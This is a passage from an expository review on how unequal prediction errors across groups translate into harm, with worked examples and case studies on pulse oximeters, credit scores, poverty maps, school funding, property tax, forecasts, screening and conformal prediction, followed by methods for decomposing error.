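Psychologists had long used this kind of shrinkage to interpret test scores before economists applied it to pay. Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, considered employers who judge workers by their test score and their group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated the model and argued that it does not produce discrimination between groups. Suppose the test has a reliability of 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for the other. The employer then expects a worker who scores 2 to be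 worth 1.6 in the first group and 1.0 in the second, and a worker who scores −2 to be worth −1.6 and −1.0. If the employer hires everyone and pays them their expected worth, the less reliable test lowers pay for high scorers and raises it for low scorers, but average pay is the same in both groups.

Phelps had mostly assumed that the test was more reliable for Black workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible, noting that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used for college entrance, predicted grades less reliably for Black students than for White students. They concluded that such models probably do not explain most discrimination in the labour market.

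Their argument depends on everyone being hired. When only 10% of applicants can be hired, low scorers are rejected with or without shrinkage, so their gains no longer offset the losses of high scorers.

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, worked out the effects of both kinds of ranking. When the groups differ only in noise, their selection rates cross at the point where half of all people are accepted. A programme that accepts 90% of people rejects the lowest 10%, so ranking by raw estimates rejects a larger share of the noisier group, which has more very low estimates as well as more very high ones.

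They also examined rules that limit the gap in selection rates, such as the US guideline that each group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest. In the example, ranking by raw estimates gives a ratio of about 0.59, which falls short of that guideline. When only the noise differs, they prove that such a limit never lowers the average quality of those selected by raw estimates. It can lower the quality of a selection based on shrunken estimates, but only by a bounded amount. In the table, equal rates likewise raise the average need from 1.36 when ranking by raw estimates, but lower it from 1.42 when ranking by shrunken estimates. They advise policymakers to find out which ranking is in use before imposing a limit.

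*Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) criticizes this line of research for ignoring how candidates respond. If an extra point on a test raises expected worth by 0.8 in one group and 0.5 in the other, people in the second group may have less reason to study, which could create a real difference between the groups where none existed.

### Are gaps in error rates misleading?

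Groups can have different rates of wrong decisions even when the model is equally good for both. In the threshold table, the same σ gives an error rate of 2.3% or 15.9% depending on the margin. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel; expanded version by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) argues that error rates are therefore a poor test of fairness. Economists call the problem infra-marginality. To see whether a decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard, we have to look at people close to the threshold, but an error rate also averages over people far from it.

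Corbett-Davies and colleagues use diabetes screening as their main example, based on a survey of about 15,000 US adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans have the disease. One recommendation is to screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%.

| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Share to screen at a risk of 1.5% | 81% | 69% |
| Share screened among people without diabetes | 79% | 67% |
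| Threshold needed to screen 75% of each group | 2.2% | 1.0% |

The second row shows the false positive rate, which differs by 12 percentage points between the groups even though the same standard applies to everyone. Closing this gap would mean not screening some Asian Americans at relatively high risk and screening some White Americans at low risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best policy gives unequal false positive rates for almost every combination of risk distributions.

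A false positive rate can fall because predictions get worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel analysed defendants in Broward County, Florida, assuming that judges detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. The chance that the model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White ones, but the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The two groups' false positive rates became equal when Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of Black defendants until that chance was 0.57, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Similarly, in one synthetic dataset in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019), a constraint meant to equalize the share of positive predictions that are wrong between two groups raised that share in both.

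Several replies accept that equal error rates are not always required but hold that the burden of mistakes still matters. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, agree that statistical measures of fairness are generally disconnected from people's welfare. But they identify conditions under which balanced error rates are equivalent to what economists call envy-freeness, where nobody would prefer the treatment someone else gets. Under those conditions, a gap in error rates shows that some people have reason to complain. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* defends a related measure, parity in error ratios, as relevant to fair treatment, while acknowledging its limitations.

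*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes equalizing people's risks of wrongful classification instead of error rates. This avoids many of the counterexamples, but the paper concedes that it conflicts with moral intuition in some common cases, such as when the predictor is itself an effect of a protected trait, and so adds a causal condition. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* argues that when groups differ in how common the outcome is, it may sometimes be permissible to give up calibration, the requirement that a given score mean the same risk in every group. It does not conclude that equal error rates are the right standard.

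Corbett-Davies and Goel list cases in which a single threshold may not be best: mistakes may harm some groups more than others, places may be limited, a decision-maker may dislike uncertainty, or a decision about one person may affect others. The recorded outcome can also be biased, for example when arrests are used to measure offences.

The objection is convincing against treating a gap in false positive rates as proof of a bad model, but it applies much less to a gap in σ, the error of the estimates themselves, because σ does not depend on the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example of why a gap in σ matters. A bank that wants to refuse Black applicants could score everyone by postcode alone and ignore income and credit history. If applicants within each postcode default equally often whatever their race, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank would turn away creditworthy people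 in high-risk areas because the scores leave out the information that would have distinguished them from their neighbours.

A check near the threshold can also reveal problems that are not due to infra-marginality. In the diabetes data, a model that leaves out race underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for White patients. A nominal threshold of 1.5% then works like a threshold of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. An analyst could detect this by comparing the share of each group that has the disease among patients with a predicted risk close to 1.5%.

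### From group errors to expected harm

With a test set whose true values are known, an analyst can estimate the harm directly, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve:

1. Write down the rule that turns predictions into actions, including thresholds, floors, caps and the number of places.
2. Apply the rule to the predictions and again to the true values. For scarce places, rerun the whole selection, because each person's result depends on everyone else's.
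3. Give a cost to each case where the two results differ. Cost missed help and needless action separately, and note who pays.
4. Average the costs over all members of each group, including those for whom nothing changed. For payments, also average the signed gains and losses, to find any systematic bias.
5. Repeat the calculation with each group's errors cut in half, to see where better predictions would prevent the most harm.
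6. Try other plausible thresholds and costs, and calculate a confidence interval for each group.

Step 2 must change when the prediction is a probability and the true outcome is yes or no, because a predicted risk of 10% was not necessarily a bad prediction if the person falls ill. The analyst should use observed rates in place of the true values and compare them with the predicted risks in each group, especially near the threshold.

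For example, suppose a council visits homes where it predicts that the indoor temperature will exceed 30 degrees in a heatwave. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees in district A and 1 degree in district B. In A, 40% of homes will be half a degree above or below the threshold, compared with 10% in B. All other homes will be 3 degrees away from it.

| | District A | District B |
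|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 homes | 63 | 32 |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 homes if the error were halved | 9 | 16 |
| Wrong decisions avoided | 54 | 16 |

District B has twice the error of district A but half as many wrong decisions. If district B's residents are older and each mistake does them twice as much harm, the expected harm is about the same in both districts. Even then, halving the error in district A would prevent more harm than halving it in district B (54 versus 32 on the same scale).

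## What studies of real decisions have found

The heatwave example used invented errors and margins. Few researchers have traced how real prediction errors affect people's health or income. Most measure the errors in real records and then simulate the decision, so the evidence on who gets worse predictions is stronger than the evidence on how much harm those predictions cause.

### Pulse oximeters

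A pulse oximeter is a small clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Clinicians use the reading to help decide who needs extra oxygen or a hospital bed. A blood sample from an artery gives a more accurate figure, but taking one is painful and slow, so most patients get only the clip.

Manufacturers report a pulse oximeter's accuracy to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a single number called Arms. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) defines Arms as the root mean square difference between the clip's readings and the blood test results across all readings and all participants, which makes it a pooled RMSE. FDA guidance from 2013 recommended an Arms of at most 3 percentage points for most finger clips. It also recommended that at least two participants or 15% of them, whichever was more, have dark skin.

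A device can meet that limit and still perform poorly for the smaller group. Suppose the RMSE is 2 points for the 85% of participants with lighter skin. For the other 15%, the device reads 3 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so their RMSE is √(9 + 9), or 4.2. The pooled RMSE is √(0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 18), or about 2.5, which is within the limit. A device that read 3 points too low for the same people would have the same RMSE, but it would cause unnecessary treatment instead of missed illness.

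Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared clip readings with blood tests in hospital patients receiving extra oxygen. Physician's Weekly (2021) gives the sample sizes: 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients at the University of Michigan, and 37,308 pairs from 7,342 White and 1,050 Black patients in a second cohort from many hospitals. The researchers counted how often the blood test showed a level below 88% when the clip read between 92% and 96%, a range that would reassure many clinicians. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) summarizes the results.

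| Blood test below 88% when the clip read 92–96% | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 12% | 4% |
| Many hospitals | 17% | 6% |

Either a systematic error or a wider spread could produce a threefold difference. Suppose the clip reads 94% and the true level follows a bell curve around that value with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The chance that the true level is below 88% is then about 4%. That chance rises to 12% if the clip reads 2 points too high on average, or if it is right on average but the standard deviation is 5.1 points.

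A clinician can use one blood test to find a pulse oximeter's constant error and subtract it from later readings, but cannot correct for a wider spread of errors this way. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2019, found both a constant error and a wider spread among Black patients. If a recent blood test had agreed well with the oximeter, White patients could be fairly confident that their blood oxygen was not below 88% when a later reading was normal, but Black patients could be less confident of this.

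Sjoding and colleagues used the race in patients' records as a stand-in for skin colour, and could study only patients whose clinicians had ordered a blood test. Their percentages are shares of paired measurements rather than of patients, since each patient supplied several pairs.

The effect on treatment is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found fairly consistent evidence that patients whose low oxygen the clip had missed did worse than other patients. It also found suggestive evidence that, among these patients, Black patients got poorer treatment than White patients, but the evidence was too limited for firm conclusions about unequal harm. Most of the studies counted how often clips missed low oxygen in each group, then separately estimated how such patients fared. That approach can't fully separate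 the harm done by a wrong reading from that done by the illness that made the oxygen low.

Sleep clinics also use pulse oximeters to grade sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during the night. According to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, found that scoring by oxygen level picked up roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events defined by airflow in Black participants than in White ones. Doctors commonly call apnoea moderate from 15 events an hour. A 20% drop would lower a count of 18 to 14.4 and move the patient into the mild category, but it would lower a count of 25 to 20 and leave the patient in the moderate category. It is not yet known how many patients missed treatment as a result.

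MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends testing pulse oximeters on more participants and asks manufacturers for data on whether accuracy differs with skin colour. It also reports that the FDA plans to list online the devices whose labels show no such difference. The draft does not cover "general wellness" oximeters, which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online.

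The draft is also non-binding, and manufacturers have often ignored such advice. Sleep Review describes an analysis of FDA clearance summaries from 1996 to 2024, which found that only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance.

The FDA had still not finalized the draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made it a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, meaning it will publish the final version if resources permit.

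In 2022 an FDA advisory panel proposed a stricter limit on Arms. A stricter pooled limit would not necessarily help the patients with the worst readings. In the example above, the manufacturer could cut the pooled figure from 2.5 to 2.2 by reducing the RMSE for lighter skin from 2 to 1.6 and leaving the other group's at 4.2. Separate limits for each group would prevent this.

### Credit scores

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how well a widely used US credit score predicts default for different groups. They combined the credit reports of 50 million consumers with property records and data on the consumers' backgrounds. Nobody can observe whether a rejected mortgage applicant would have repaid the loan, so they looked at whether these applicants defaulted on other debts, such as a car loan.

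The score predicted default less well for minority and low-income applicants. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, was 7% to 9% lower for them. Another measure of fit, R², was 16% to 18% lower.

Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training, and tried machine-learning methods with hundreds of inputs, but the gap in prediction quality hardly narrowed. Differences in the credit files, such as short histories, past defaults and few types of loan, explained about half of the gap.

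To estimate the effect on approvals, they modeled a lender who sees a noisy score and some other information and knows how noisy the score is for each group. The hard part was measuring the risk of applicants near the approval line. US regulators periodically examine banks' lending to their local communities, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. The default records of the extra borrowers indicate how risky applicants near the line were.

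In the model, the standard deviation of the noise in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. In simulations, increasing the noise by that much lowered the AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, by only 5%, so a small gap in AUC can hide a large gap in noise. Making the scores equally precise would cut the difference in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would come from refusing fewer people to whom it was efficient to lend.

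That estimate comes from a simulation and depends on the assumed shape of the risk distribution. The model also leaves out interest rates, although lenders often respond to uncertainty by charging more. As with scarce places, noise can lower or raise a group's approval rate through shrinkage towards the group average, depending on how strict the lender is. The result therefore depends on the model's estimates of both the noise and each group's underlying risk.

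Being refused a loan also tends to lead to further refusals. Someone who can't borrow can't build a repayment record, so their next score is based on little information too. Blattner and Nelson call this persistence "credit score hysteresis".

### Satellite maps and aid

In many poorer countries, household surveys cover only a small part of the territory. Researchers fill the gaps with poverty maps. They train a model on the surveyed places to predict wealth from features of satellite images, then use it to estimate wealth everywhere else. Governments have used such maps to direct aid in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

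Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested the approach in ten countries. In each, they trained a model on a random 75% of regions and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times. They used rank correlation to measure how well the map ordered regions by wealth, with 1 meaning a perfect order. They also simulated an aid programme for the poorest 20% of regions.

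| Range over the ten countries | Whole country | Urban regions only | Rural regions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with measured wealth | 0.71–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.40–0.82 |
| Share of the poorest fifth that the programme reaches | 54–71% | 46–65% | 38–73% |

The national figures are better largely because the images show whether a place is built up. Towns are usually richer than villages, so a map can rank much of the country correctly without distinguishing poor neighbourhoods from rich ones. A ministry that relied on the national accuracy to plan an urban programme would overestimate the map's accuracy in urban areas.

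Two kinds of error shift aid in opposite directions. Predictions shrink towards the average, which makes poor rural regions look richer than they are. In eight of the countries, rural areas got 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than they would have if it had been allocated by surveyed wealth. The maps also tend to show any built-up area as well-off. In the Philippines and the United States, where wealth is less closely tied to urbanization, this second error outweighed the first, so rural areas got 2 to 3 percentage points too much of the aid and the programme missed some of the urban poor.

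Aiken and colleagues checked whether any equally large error would have had the same effect. They added random noise to the surveyed wealth until it had the same mean squared error as the satellite predictions. In the Philippines and the United States, the noise shifted aid away from rural areas, while the satellite predictions shifted it towards them. Two sets of predictions with the same average error can therefore favour different people.

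Even the direction of a group's average error can mislead. In Nigeria, the map on average ranked rural regions as poorer than they were, yet rural areas got too little aid. This can happen because only errors that move a region across the cut-off for the poorest fifth affect the allocation, while errors among the richer regions can dominate the average.

The national programmes also missed 29% to 46% of the poorest regions, which a shift of a few percentage points between town and country doesn't show. Aiken and colleagues could match the urban and rural shares of aid by setting a separate cut-off for each when they knew which regions were urban, but this correction stopped working when they had to predict that from the images. Separate cut-offs also leave the order of regions within each category unchanged, so they don't make it easier to tell a poor neighbourhood from a rich one on the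 map.

The programmes were hypothetical and selected whole regions. A correctly chosen region contains some households that are not poor, and a rejected one contains some that are, so the figures don't show how many poor people would miss out.

### School funding

Survey error can misdirect public money even when no satellite data are used. Pujol and colleagues cite an estimate that US agencies use Census Bureau data to distribute at least $675 billion a year. The $6.5 billion in school grants described in the previous section is part of Title I, a programme that gave out $14.4 billion in 2015.

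*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) treats the spending figure in the formula as known and only the count of eligible pupils as uncertain, so an error in the count causes a proportional error in the grant. If each eligible child brings in $1,500, undercounting by 20 children costs a district $30,000. That is 20% of the grant in a district with 100 eligible children, but 0.2% in one with 10,000.

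*Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (Steed et al., 2022) compared the effects of two sources of error on Title I grants: the Census Bureau's much-criticized privacy noise and the ordinary error already present in the poverty estimates. In the simulations, ordinary error misallocated about $1 billion and strong privacy noise added about $50 million, so an audit of the privacy noise alone would have missed about 95% of the misallocation. The losses from ordinary error fell particularly on marginalized groups.

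These grants are also simulated, and the dollar losses don't measure the effect on pupils. Because total funding is fixed, overpaying one district leaves less for the others. Steed and colleagues found that changing the funding rules could reduce the unequal effects of both kinds of error without improving the data.

### Property tax

Property assessors have used an official measure of unequal error for decades. In much of the United States, a local assessor estimates the value of every home, and the owner pays tax in proportion to that estimate. To check the estimates, the assessor divides the assessed value of each recently sold home by its sale price. The coefficient of dispersion (COD) summarizes how much these ratios vary:

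COD = 100 × (average distance of the ratios from their median) / (median ratio)

Suppose two districts each have five recent sales.

| Sale price | Assessment ratio, district A | Assessment ratio, district B |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| $200,000 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| $300,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $400,000 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| $500,000 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Both districts have a median ratio of 1.0. In each, the distances from the median are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 in some order. They average 0.12, so the COD is 12. The 2013 standard of the International Association of Assessing Officers recommends a COD between 5 and 15 for most single-family homes, and both districts meet it.

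In district A, however, the owners of cheap homes pay too much. If the district has to raise $15,000 from these five homes, accurate assessments would let it tax each home at 1% of its value. The assessments in district A add up to $1.4 million instead of $1.5 million, so the rate has to be 1.07% of the assessed value. The owner of the $100,000 home pays $1,286, or 1.29% of its price, and the owner of the $500,000 home pays $4,286, or 0.86%.

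Like the variance, the COD does not show who has the large errors, so here it hides the people an auditor should be looking for.

In *Reassessing the Property Tax*, Berry (2021) found district A's pattern across the United States. Using millions of home sales, he calculated that the effective tax rate on a home in the bottom tenth of its jurisdiction by value is typically more than double the rate on a home in the top tenth.

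Noise in sale prices can create part of such a pattern even when assessments are accurate. Suppose two homes are each worth $100,000, and the assessor values both correctly. One owner sells in a hurry for $90,000, and the other finds a keen buyer at $110,000. The ratios of assessed value to sale price are 1.11 and 0.91, so the cheaper sale appears over-assessed. Sorting homes by the average of sale price and assessed value, instead of by sale price alone, removes most of this effect.

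The assessors' standard includes a separate check, the price-related differential, which is the average ratio divided by the ratio of total assessments to total prices. The standard recommends a value between 0.98 and 1.03. District B's differential is exactly 1, while District A's is 1 / (1.4 / 1.5), or 1.07, which is outside the recommended range. The standard is advisory unless a state adopts it, so an assessor can publish a good COD and do nothing about a bad differential.

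### Deaths after wrong temperature forecasts

The direction of an error also matters in weather forecasts. In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) matched twelve years of US death records with official day-ahead temperature forecasts. They compared days with similar actual temperatures but different forecasts, so that any difference in deaths would reflect what people had expected and not the heat or cold itself.

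When a forecast was too mild, so that a hot day was hotter or a cold day colder than predicted, more people died. When it was too extreme, deaths did not fall. The effects of the two kinds of error on deaths therefore don't cancel out, as with errors around a funding floor. If each forecast that is too mild causes two deaths and each that is too extreme prevents none, a town with equal numbers of both errors, all of the same size, has a mean signed error of zero but an average of one death per error. Shrader and colleagues estimate that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year in the United States.

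Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring harm directly, because it uses real forecasts and real deaths. We can't assume from it that the number of deaths per degree of error is the same in other countries. The forecasts Linsenmeier and Shrader examined were less accurate for poor countries, but a warning also saves fewer lives where people have nowhere cool to go.

### Better predictions that changed few decisions

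Large errors can do little damage, as in diabetes screening. The previous section described a model that leaves out race and therefore underestimates risk for Asian patients. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used a US health survey of about 18,000 adults to work out how much damage that error does.

The errors were substantial. Among Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes, while among White patients with a predicted risk of 2%, just under 1.5% did. Adding race to the model's inputs largely corrected both errors.

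To value the correction, Coots and colleagues set the cost of screening one person at 1 and the benefit of detecting a case at 70. Screening a person with risk r is then worth 70r − 1, which is positive when r exceeds about 1.4%. They put the cost of a screening at roughly $100, including the patient's time. The last column of the table shows the average gain divided by the share of people whose recommendation changed.

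| | Same recommendation from both models | Average gain per person | Gain per changed recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.77 | $49 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 | $23 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 | $1 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 | $1 |

The average gain across the population was about $1.50. Most people were far enough from the threshold that the correction didn't change their recommendation. Those whose recommendation did change were close to the point where screening is worth about as much as it costs.

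Whether these gains are negligible depends partly on how they are framed. One in six Asian adults got a different recommendation, and about a million Asian Americans have a predicted risk of 1%. If their true risk is 2%, screening each of them would be worth 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 units, or $40, for a total of about $40 million. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that the total is much larger than the per-person figures suggest. They weigh it against possible harms of using race, such as lower trust in doctors.

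*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) later found the same pattern for three other diseases. In this paper, one unit of gain is one correct intervention, meaning one person treated or screened who has, or would develop, the disease.

| | Same decision from both models | Benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from adding race |
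|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The researchers treated the predictions that used race as the truth, so those predictions could not come out worse than the ones without it. They also made the predictions without race by averaging over race instead of training a new model, which might have done better with inputs such as income.

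The result depends on having enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. In the diabetes paper, Coots and colleagues suppose that clinics can screen only the riskiest half of adults, which would raise the threshold to about 6%. Screening a person at that risk is worth 70 × 0.06 − 1 = 3.2 units, or $320, so screening the wrong person instead is a real loss. Minority groups would then gain about ten times as much from the more accurate model as they do without rationing. For heart disease, if only the riskiest quarter of people could get statins, Black patients would gain about 80 units per 10,000 from the more accurate model. Without rationing, no group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 for any of the three diseases.

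### Equal coverage, less equal decisions

In one set of experiments, a correction for unequal error made people's decisions less equal. The method, conformal prediction, gives a list of plausible answers instead of a single one. The developer first runs the model on cases with known answers and scores each possible answer, with higher scores for answers to which the model gives a lower probability. The developer then chooses a cut-off so that about 90% of the correct answers score below it. For a new case, the list contains every answer that scores below the cut-off.

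Coverage is the share of lists that contain the correct answer. With a single cut-off, coverage tends to be lower for groups whose answers are harder to predict. Many researchers have treated equal coverage as the standard of fairness, and a developer can achieve it by choosing a separate cut-off for each group. The group with harder predictions then gets longer lists, which are less helpful.

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested the effect on 600 paid volunteers. Each volunteer did one of three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming it from a short biography, or recognizing the emotion in a voice recording. Each did 50 trials, either without help or with one kind of list.

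Cresswell and colleagues divided the odds of a correct answer with the lists by the odds without them, separately for each group of people in the photographs, biographies or recordings. The last two columns show the highest of these ratios divided by the lowest, so 1 means the lists helped equally for every group.

| Task | Coverage gap, one cut-off | Coverage gap, separate cut-offs | Gap in list length, one cut-off | Gap in list length, separate cut-offs | Inequality of help, one cut-off | Inequality of help, separate cut-offs |
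|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 11.4 points | 2.6 | 0.75 answers | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | 2.7 points | 0.0 | 0.03 answers | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices, by gender | 3.9 points | 0.6 | 0.07 answers | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Separate cut-offs narrowed the coverage gap in every task but widened the gap in how much the lists helped. On photographs of older people, volunteers with these lists did slightly worse than volunteers with no help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

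Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing the length of the lists instead. However, one method they tested, which fixes the average length of the lists, gave women and men lists of almost identical length for the biographies (a gap of 0.01), and the inequality of help was still 1.34, slightly higher than with separate cut-offs. Equal length therefore does not guarantee equal help either, and a developer would do better to measure the decisions.

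The volunteers were not doctors or recruiters, and a wrong answer had little effect on them. But their choices were real and the researchers assigned the lists at random, so the evidence on cause and effect is stronger than in most of the other cases.

### Why some errors mattered more

The cases differ in how close people are to a threshold, whether predictions are too high or too low, whether the benefit is scarce, and whether anyone can correct a mistake.

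| Case | Margin to the threshold | Direction of error | Scarcity | Chance to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse oximeters | Small for many patients | Too high more often for Black patients | Only when hospitals are full | A blood test, if someone suspects a problem |
| Credit scores | Matters most near the approval line | Both ways | No fixed number of loans | Slow, because refusal keeps the record thin |
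| Aid maps | Small for regions near the poorest fifth | Varies by country | Fixed number of places | A local survey |
| School funding | Most errors change the grant | Both ways | Fixed pot | Later estimates, after the school year |
| Property tax | Every error changes the bill | Too high for cheap homes | Fixed sum to raise | An appeal |
| Temperature forecasts | Varies by person | Harm when too mild | None | None once the day has passed |
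| Disease screening | Small where decisions change | Varies by group and disease | None, unless rationed | A later check-up |
| Prediction lists | No threshold | Longer lists for harder groups | None | The person can choose an answer outside the list |

Small errors did the most harm where the cut-off was far from the point at which acting and not acting are equally good. Many people are near a threshold in both oximeter readings and diabetes risk scores. A patient whose true oxygen level is below 88% needs treatment even if the oximeter reads higher, while a person with a diabetes risk of 1.6% gains almost nothing from screening.

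The evidence is cleaner for scarcity than for the other factors because Coots and colleagues changed the threshold and kept the predictions the same. The other comparisons are between different populations, decisions and kinds of harm, so they can't establish how much each factor contributes. Researchers are also more likely to study systems they already suspect of harm, so the list may overstate how often unequal error matters.

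The direction of the errors was decisive for oximeters, property tax and temperature forecasts, but the usual summaries (Arms, the COD and the RMSE, respectively) discard it. Each group's mean signed error would have revealed the problem with oximeters and property tax, but not with temperature forecasts, where errors that average zero still lead to deaths. For those forecasts, the analyst has to count the harmful errors separately.

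None of these studies varied how easily people could correct a mistake. People often have unequal chances to correct one, since an owner has to notice an excessive assessment and know how to appeal, and a patient with a falsely normal reading has no obvious reason to ask for a blood test.

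## Finding the cause of unequal error and reducing it

A blood test or a tax appeal can correct a bad prediction, but preventing one is better. How to do that depends on why the model does worse for a group. If the model lacks an important input, more training data helps little. Adding an input also helps little when the model is too simple to use it.

### Bias, retraining variance and noise

A group's squared error depends on irreducible noise, retraining variance and bias. The bias is the difference between the best possible prediction for a sample and the average prediction over many training runs, each on new data from the same source. For any sample,

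expected squared error = bias² + retraining variance + irreducible noise

Suppose the best possible forecast for a town is 19 degrees, and the actual temperature is equally likely to be 18 or 20. Half of the training runs produce a forecast of 14 and half produce 18. The average forecast is 16, so the bias is 3 degrees and its square is 9. Each forecast is 2 degrees from the average, so the retraining variance is 4. The noise is 1. These three terms add up to 14, which is also the average of the squares of the four possible errors (−4, −6, 0 and −2).

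Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, averaged each term over the members of a group. The gap between two groups' errors is then the sum of three differences, one for each term, and each difference needs its own remedy.

| What differs between the groups | Usual cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit both groups | A more flexible model |
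| Retraining variance | Too few training samples from one group, or more varied inputs in it | More samples |
| Noise | The inputs reveal less about one group's outcomes | New inputs |

The spherical wavelets that improved predictions for islands are one remedy for bias, because they let the network represent shapes it could not represent well before.

Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model can have the same expected error for both only if the developer adds information or accepts more bias or variance than the best possible model has. The second option makes predictions for at least one group less accurate than they could be.

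The split is less simple for right-or-wrong predictions because variation between training runs can reduce error. If 70% of runs give the wrong answer for a person, a run chosen at random has a 70% chance of being wrong, but a model that always gave the majority answer would be wrong every time. In the formula for these predictions, retraining variance therefore lowers the expected error wherever the majority answer is not the best one.

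### Estimating each part

An analyst can estimate retraining variance by resampling the training data, retraining the model and comparing the predictions for the same test samples. Noise and bias are much harder to estimate because both depend on a best possible model that nobody has. Chen and colleagues estimated rough bounds on noise with several methods, including checking how often people with very similar inputs have different outcomes. When comparing two models on the same group, an analyst can estimate the difference in their bias because the noise is the same for both and cancels.

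A learning curve is often more practical. The analyst trains the model on increasing numbers of samples, n, and fits each group's error with the curve

error = a × n^(−b) + c

The first term shrinks as the sample size n grows. The constant c combines the noise with any bias that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose a group's error is 0.30 with 1,000 samples, 0.25 with 4,000 and 0.225 with 16,000. The gap between the error and 0.20 halves each time n quadruples, so b is 0.5 and c is 0.20. Even unlimited data of the same kind would lower the error only to 0.20. Real curves are less regular, and Chen and colleagues warn that c is often hard to estimate because the first term dominates at practical sample sizes.

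The first of three tests of these methods used a model that predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%, and fitted curves suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Among people earning $50,000 or less, the model wrongly classified 11.1% of men and 3.3% of women as high earners. The curves suggested that this gap would stay at about 8 points however many records the developer added.

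Noise probably accounts for part of the difference in error between men and women, since one method put the lowest achievable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. To find out which inputs might be missing, Chen and colleagues looked for groups in which the gap between men and women was unusually large. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. The available inputs may predict pay better for male managers than for female managers, in which case more detailed data on managerial jobs could help.

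The second task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 70.8% of the data, but predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. So a group's share of the training data does not determine its error. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

In the third task, predicting book ratings from the text of reviews, the mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The analysis suggested that collecting more reviews of the under-represented gender might remove the whole gap.

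In preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group raised the error for every group, because each model had fewer samples to learn from.

### Finding the subgroups with FairTree

These methods need groups to compare. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a technique that psychologists use to find exam questions unfair to some test-takers. The program searches the recorded traits for subgroups and reports whether their errors differ in average or in spread.

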